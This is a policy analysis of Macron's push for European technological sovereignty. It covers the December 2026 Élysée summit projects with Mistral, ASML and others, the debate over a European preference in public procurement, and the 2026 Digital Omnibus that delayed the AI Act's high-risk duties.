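On 2 December 2026 Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired a summit of political and business leaders at the Élysée. It centred on eight companies: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. The Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) gives the aim as a change of scale for European technology. Macron told the closing session that Europeans had "no other choice" than to accelerate. Von der Leyen had sounded relaxed about the frontier in September, but she now said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. She wanted investment to go where dependence was riskiest.

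The companies brought eight projects, several of which Hürriyet Daily News described in *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Mistral and ASML, the Dutch supplier of chip-making machines, plan to build computing capacity. BMW, Siemens and Mistral are to develop models for designing and testing vehicles. Airbus and Mistral will use AI in work on a lower-emission aircraft. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total.

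The French presidency, which hosted the summit, expects the eight companies' projects to add as much as €150 billion a year to European output between 2030 and 2035. That would be a little under 1% of the EU economy, a large effect for eight projects.

BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML want to create chip design centres for cars, aircraft and robots. *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* (Kitson, 2026) describes a privately funded centre, proposed by the European Commission's envoy for industrial AI, that would produce its first designs by 2028. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said it was time to act after so many reports, but the companies had not yet settled the funding or the details.

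The same evening the Élysée published the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), which sets out "conditions for success" and ends with a joint call for action. The summit's most useful political result may be the list of customers. BMW and Airbus agreed to work with Mistral, which a preference in public procurement can't make private companies do, though they can also change their minds.

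### What EU law contains

The preference has gone furthest in defence, one of the two sectors Macron named. In May 2025, governments agreed to €150 billion of joint defence loans. Products bought with these loans must generally get at least 65% of their components, by cost, from the EU, Ukraine or a few close partners. This required no treaty change because the EU attached the condition to its own money.

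European preference is contested even in defence. La Lettre's *Paris ready to slam the door in Berlin's face* (2026) reported in September that the German government was trying to weaken a preference clause in the negotiations on the next EU budget. French officials were preparing to work with a few allied countries instead if the talks failed.

Two proposed laws would extend the preference to civilian procurement. One, the European Commission's *Industrial Accelerator Act* (2026), is meant to speed up industrial production and decarbonisation in strategic sectors. Agence Europe reported in *Industrial Accelerator Act, Stéphane Séjourné calls on EU's economic sectors* that the planned text included minimum shares of European content or labour in public procurement and car production. Séjourné, the commissioner in charge and a former foreign minister under Macron, was then asking companies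 and trade unions to defend the plan against foreign lobbying. The proposal would amend existing laws on clean-technology manufacturing and construction products, so it has little to do with AI.

The relevant proposal for AI is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission presented in June 2026 in a package that also covered chips and open-source software (Aldane, *European Commission tables tech sovereignty package for AI, cloud and opensource*). Euronews reported that the act had a mixed reception (*EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception*, 2026).

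*The Role of European Preference in Europe's Economic Strategy* (2026), published in April by CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, predicted that these two laws and a coming revision of the procurement rules would require member states to apply a European preference for the first time. That now looks optimistic for cloud services, since Ströbele Romero found that American companies could still take part under the plans for "sovereign" clouds.

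Neither proposal binds public buyers until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. In September, the German government was still asking for broader "Made with Europe" rules that would also count goods from partner countries (Euronews, *Germany seeks wider 'Made with Europe' rules in clash with France*, 2026). In November, members of the European Parliament were pushing to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers (Euronews, *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure*, 2026). The final rules could therefore be stricter or looser than the proposals.

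Macron had wanted the preference in the treaties, where a later majority could not easily remove it. An ordinary law doesn't need all 27 governments to agree, so it is far easier to pass but also easier to repeal.

### The case against

The simplest objection to a European preference is cost. Prices tend to rise when there are fewer bidders, and if a European offer costs 20% more on a €10 million contract, a hospital or city has €2 million less for everything else. Quality may be the bigger problem in AI, because a public body that has to use a weaker model gets worse software for years, while the private companies it deals with can buy the best.

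Supporters answer that European suppliers will never catch up without customers. This is the old argument for protecting young industries. Such protection has had mixed results, because protected companies also have less reason to improve. A preference that applies only between comparable offers, or only to sensitive uses, would limit the damage but also create less demand for European suppliers.

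The risk of American retaliation is a more serious objection. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named Mistral, SAP and Siemens among the European companies that could face restrictions if the EU kept applying digital rules the American government considers discriminatory. A preference that shut out American cloud companies would probably anger that government more, and could also breach the WTO procurement agreement. The agreement's national security exception might cover a defence ministry's servers but is unlikely to cover a school's.

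*Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation on Public Procurement* (2026), by the French industry lobby France Industrie, replies that the United States, China and India already favour their own companies, and cites the Buy American Act. This is partly right, but the American case is less clear than the lobby suggests, because the US government waives that act on larger federal contracts for suppliers from countries in the WTO agreement, including EU members. The lobby also cites Draghi, whose report recommended minimum quotas of local production for clean technology and defence. Like Macron at the Sorbonne, he did not propose them for AI.

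A European company can own the data centre, write the software and train the model, and still depend on Nvidia for chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to 17 of the 27 EU countries, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. A preference for European cloud services would not have helped with such a cap. It does protect against a foreign supplier suddenly cutting off a model or an online service, which is a more immediate risk because chips already installed keep working. Europe also has some leverage, since the makers of the most advanced chips need ASML's machines.

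Supporters of a preference also have to decide who counts as European. Bleu, which is owned by Capgemini and Orange, sells Microsoft's cloud software from French data centres. It would qualify under a rule based on ownership, but buying from it would not let Europe manage without American technology. A rule based only on where the servers are would admit Microsoft itself, although American law can oblige US companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

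The more trade-minded governments are aware of these problems, and they don't all side with the German government. The Dutch, long among the strongest defenders of open markets, now organise summits with Macron, and in September they agreed with France that public procurement should help build a European quantum industry. Their agreement is milder than an obligation to buy European, and it covers a field that Europe still has a fair chance of leading.

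### After Macron

Macron cannot stand in the spring 2027 presidential election because the French constitution allows only two consecutive terms. Judging by the main camps' earlier programmes, his possible successors might mean very different things by "preference". Marine Le Pen of the National Rally campaigned in 2022 for giving French companies priority in public contracts. Raphaël Glucksmann, who led the Socialist list in the 2024 European elections, proposed a "Buy European Act". Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the radical left, has put more emphasis on free software and public control of data.

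None of these was a policy for AI. Glucksmann's is closest to what Macron now asks for. Le Pen's would conflict with the EU's ban on discriminating between member states, and it would disadvantage the German and Dutch companies that the December projects depend on.

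## What did the speech mean by less regulation, and how did that reach the AI Act?

In the Sorbonne speech, Macron asked for lighter rules on business in general. He didn't mention the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In July 2026 the EU postponed that law's most demanding requirements, with his government's support. Other governments, many companies and the European Commission had also wanted a delay, so the speech contributed little to it. The rules for developers of large AI models, which Macron had attacked most directly, stayed in force.

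### What he meant by simplification

Macron said Europe was missing its economic goals because it was "over-regulating, under-investing, too open and not sufficiently defending our interests". His remedy for over-regulation was simplification, the EU's word for reducing the burden of existing rules. He used the word for two different policies. The first was replacing 27 national systems with a single European one so that a start-up could sell to 450 million people from the beginning, although creating a single system usually takes new EU law. The second was trimming EU rules that had gone into "excessive detail" and kept companies from planning ahead.

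To reduce regulation, Macron wanted the EU to review the thresholds and obligations for small and medium-sized companies, consult businesses, citizens and regions while drafting rules, and give governments more flexibility in applying them. He summed this up as "more trust and less text". He called for several waves of simplification over the next five-year term, "without removing any of our ambitions".

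That last condition separates simplification from deregulation, at least in principle. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because a reporting duty that looks like paperwork may be an authority's only way to find out whether a company is meeting the aim.

Macron's examples included bank-capital rules and the "aberrant standards" that had angered farmers, but none concerned AI.

### Was he already aiming at the AI Act?

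When Macron spoke, the European Parliament had passed the AI Act and the member states were about to give their final approval, which came on 21 May 2024. The law bans a few uses of AI and sets heavy obligations for high-risk systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit or policing. It sets separate obligations for developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies build their products on.

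Macron had criticised the AI Act while negotiators were still working on it. In November 2023 he told a start-up event that regulation should be "controlled, not punitive" and should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). A rule on uses applies to a bank that scores loan applicants with AI and to the company that sells it the system, while a rule on the technology applies to whoever trained the underlying model, whatever customers do with it.

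The French government therefore wanted only voluntary rules for foundation models, and Germany and Italy backed it. DataEthics' *How the EU Became World Champion in Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* attributes Macron's position to Mistral, whose main competitors worked under voluntary rules in the United States and Britain. Cédric O, Macron's former digital minister, was advising the company at the time. On 8 December 2023, after almost 40 hours of talks, negotiators instead agreed on binding duties for these models.

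Three days later, Macron responded in Toulouse. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023) presented his remarks as a rejection of all AI regulation and quoted his warning about regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent". The longer quotation in French Tech Journal's *French Tech News* (2023) shows a narrower complaint, that Europe would be the first place in the world to "regulate much more than the others" on foundation models. Macron asked for regular reviews, and said Europe would have to return to the subject if it lost "leaders or pioneers" because of the law. He was asking for one part of the AI Act to be revised if it did damage, rather than opposing the whole Act.

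France may also have wanted exemptions unrelated to competitiveness. A left-wing opposition deputy told the Assemblée nationale, citing a source quoted by the investigative outlet Disclose, that France alone had asked to exclude all policing from the law. This account is second-hand and was relayed by a political opponent, so it warrants some caution.

The one good reason to read the Sorbonne speech as a comment on the AI Act is that Macron said it was time "to stop the over-regulation" two sentences after warning that the location of AI would soon be settled. Anyone who remembered his remarks in Toulouse could connect that phrase to the Act.

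The rest of the speech suggests otherwise. The passage on simplification doesn't mention AI, and Macron listed the EU's digital laws among the achievements of the previous seven years because they regulate "both content and the market". The French text, Macron (2024), calls them "directives sur le numérique". He most likely meant the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers competition. Negotiators had agreed on both during France's presidency of the Council in 2022. All 27 governments had endorsed the compromise on the AI Act in February 2024, so attacking it would have meant disowning his own government's decision. Thierry Breton, the commissioner who had championed the law, was in the audience, and Macron thanked him for his work on vaccines.

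Macron's speech is better read as a complaint about business rules in general. AI companies, farmers and banks would all have gained from what he asked for, but his requests were too general to be turned into an amendment to the AI Act.

### Strict on platforms, silent on AI risk

Macron treated AI as an industry to win. He didn't discuss accidents, the use of AI for cyberattacks or weapons, or the possibility that people might lose control of very capable systems, although France had already formally recognized that AI could be dangerous. In November 2023 it had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm, and it had agreed to host a later summit in the same series. Macron himself had never put much weight on such dangers. Vanham and Gordon reported in *France President Emmanuel Macron isn't worried about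 A.I. destroying humanity* (2023) that in June 2023 he was not worried about that outcome and wanted to "invest like crazy".

He did ask for stricter rules on online platforms, in much stronger language than he used about red tape. He called a democratic digital order "a matter of survival". He proposed a European digital age of majority of 15, below which parents would control their children's access to online activities. Platforms would have to employ moderators or face the closure of certain sites. He said some platforms had fewer than ten moderators who spoke French. He also wanted to ban racist, antisemitic and hateful content online, and propaganda that destabilises elections.

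Some of this is about AI, although Macron did not say so. The platform algorithms he mentioned use machine learning to choose what each person sees. But he never connected them with the AI industry he wanted to build, and he did not mention AI-generated fakes, even though the European elections were approaching.

### From Paris to Berlin

Macron applied his simplification message to AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where he also celebrated €109 billion of investment pledges. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), he told investors "we will simplify" and said Europe had to "synchronize with the rest of the world". He was mostly talking about speed. His examples were authorisations and clinical trials, and he promised to build data centres as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame, with a fixed deadline,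 streamlined procedures and somebody in charge. He left "smart regulation" to the next day's talks between leaders and again did not name the AI Act.

Silicon UK's *France, EU Promise Simplified Regulation For AI Growth* reported that the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, made a similar promise to cut red tape, and noted that earlier summits in the series had focused on safety. GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* described France as more interested in attracting investment than in leading on regulation, and dated the change to late 2023. That change was already under way when Macron gave the Sorbonne speech.

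The specific request to delay the AI Act came nine months later, at the Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, backed a 12-month freeze on the duties for high-risk systems (CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*). The two governments made the request in a joint statement (The Express Tribune's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'*). Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, called for a "radical simplification" of the rules, and Macron said, "We have to innovate before regulating" (AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025)).

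France was late to this campaign. CADE noted that Germany had already asked to "stop the clock" and that Sweden and Czechia had argued for a delay for months. In July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had called for a two-year pause, and in September Draghi had wanted to pause the high-risk rules. American technology companies were also complaining, as Hallam and Jones mentioned in *Germany news* (2025). The European Commission had already drafted a postponement. A leaked version moved the date for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, four months later than France and Germany were asking for. French and German support helped the proposal through the Council, but the two countries can't have been its source.

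A week after Berlin, Macron returned to simplification at an AI conference in Paris, describing it as a way to "dismantle the tariffs we inflicted on our own economies". His best example was the "28th regime", a planned EU-wide form of company law that businesses could choose instead of national law, according to Science|Business' *France leads push for widespread adoption of European AI*. This resembled what he had said at the Sorbonne about giving start-ups one European market, and it did not concern AI safety rules.

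### What the EU changed

The European Commission submitted its amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025 (Council of the European Union, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once the technical standards were ready, or on a final date if they never were. The European Parliament and the governments preferred fixed dates and reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*), and the Council followed on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

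| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of foundation models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

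Nudification apps turn photographs of clothed people into fake nude images. Agence Europe linked the ban to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the ban covers systems that produce intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The ban started to apply three days before this account ends on 5 December 2026, so there is no record of enforcement yet.

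According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment also gives companies broader legal permission to process personal data when checking their systems for bias, and it expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor. The National Law Review warned companies not to mistake the changes for a broad pause, since the rest of the law still applies.

The amendment to the AI Act partly matches what Macron asked for in the Sorbonne speech. He got the waves of simplification he wanted. The amendment is part of the EU's seventh "omnibus" package, as the Council's statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* shows, and it extends some of the relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones. It also keeps the Act's aims, as he had asked. But he had wanted more national flexibility too, and the amendment moves power to Brussels by strengthening the AI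 Office.

The outcome looks odder when compared with Macron's position in 2023, when he said Europe should regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology alone. The EU postponed the high-risk duties, which are rules on uses, but the duties for foundation models, which he complained about in Toulouse, have applied since August 2025.

### The argument over the delay

Critics saw simplification as deregulation. Three NGOs wrote to Virkkunen that the plans went "far beyond mere simplification" and would weaken the AI Act and the EU's privacy laws, as Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025) reported. Members of the European Parliament told Euronews that reopening the law would open "Pandora's box" and mostly benefit large American companies. Tech Policy Press' *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Startups on Stage* also described simplification as a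 deregulatory agenda. Spain and the Netherlands objected that a delay would weaken the safeguards before anyone had seen them work.

Le Hénanff argued that the AI Act "comes with too many uncertainties", and that these slowed European companies down while the United States and China led the race. Her German colleague, Karsten Wildberger, wanted Europe to build products first and then check carefully whether they were safe. The European Commission gave a more practical reason: the technical standards were late.

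The missing standards justified some delay. The AI Act states many duties in general terms, such as the requirement that training data be sufficiently representative, and standards turn these into tests a company can carry out. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it has to interpret the law itself and hope that the authorities agree, which is easier for a large company with many lawyers than for a start-up. The economist Philippe Aghion said at the Paris conference that established companies know how to navigate regulation and newcomers don't.

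Le Hénanff's argument is weaker because postponing a law shortly before it applies also creates uncertainty, and it penalises companies that prepared on time. Because the dates are fixed, the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished, so the same dispute could return next year.

The delay leaves the people these systems assess with less protection. Privacy and discrimination law will still protect a job applicant whom software rejects in 2027, but the employer and the software company will not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements on human oversight, record-keeping and data quality. The extra sixteen months will also leave more systems exempt after the delay ends, because private companies can generally keep using a high-risk system that was on the market before the deadline without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly.

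AI safety researchers had less at stake in this amendment than civil liberties groups did. The catastrophic risks that concern many of them come mainly from the most capable models, and the EU did not change the rules for those models. They were disappointed by the Paris summit instead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a former safety researcher, called it a missed opportunity because it had given too little attention to the risks of fast-improving AI. Macron's envoy for AI, Anne Bouverot, saw this shift in focus as progress. She said in November 2025 that fears about AI used to be "almost science fiction-like" and had since become more focused, mainly on democracy, disinformation and jobs.

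### Safe spaces and children

Macron's tone changed again on 19 February 2026, when he spoke at the AI summit hosted by the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, in New Delhi. Three months after promising to innovate before regulating, he presented Europe's rules as an advantage. He described Europe as a safe place for innovation and investment, said that "safe spaces win in the long run", and rejected the claim by "some misinformed friends" that Europe was "blindly focused on regulation", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). He also linked this to sovereignty, saying that no country had to serve only as a market where foreign companies sell their models and take people's data.

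DW wrote that Macron had emphasised AI safety. By safety he meant protection from abuse, especially for children, and he still didn't talk about accidents or loss of control. But he had now linked AI with child protection, which he had kept separate at the Sorbonne, by making the protection of children "against AI and digital abuse" a priority of France's G7 presidency. He added that protecting children was civilisation and not regulation. This distinction helps him argue for fewer rules and a new ban at the same time.

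The ban was the age limit of 15 from the Sorbonne speech. France had passed a law in July 2023 that required parental consent for children under 15 to join social networks, but it never took effect because the European Commission objected that it conflicted with EU law. In January 2026 the National Assembly voted for an outright ban on social networks for under-15s. Macron told the summit in February that France was "embarking on a process", with Greece and Spain among the countries supporting it.

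The EU has no common digital age of majority. Its privacy law lets each country set the age, between 13 and 16, at which children can consent to the use of their data, and France chose 15. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social networks and AI companions. Macron had good reason to ask for a European rule, because France can set a minimum age by law but can't easily make the large platforms check users' ages. Many of them have their EU headquarters in Ireland, and the European Commission supervises the biggest ones.
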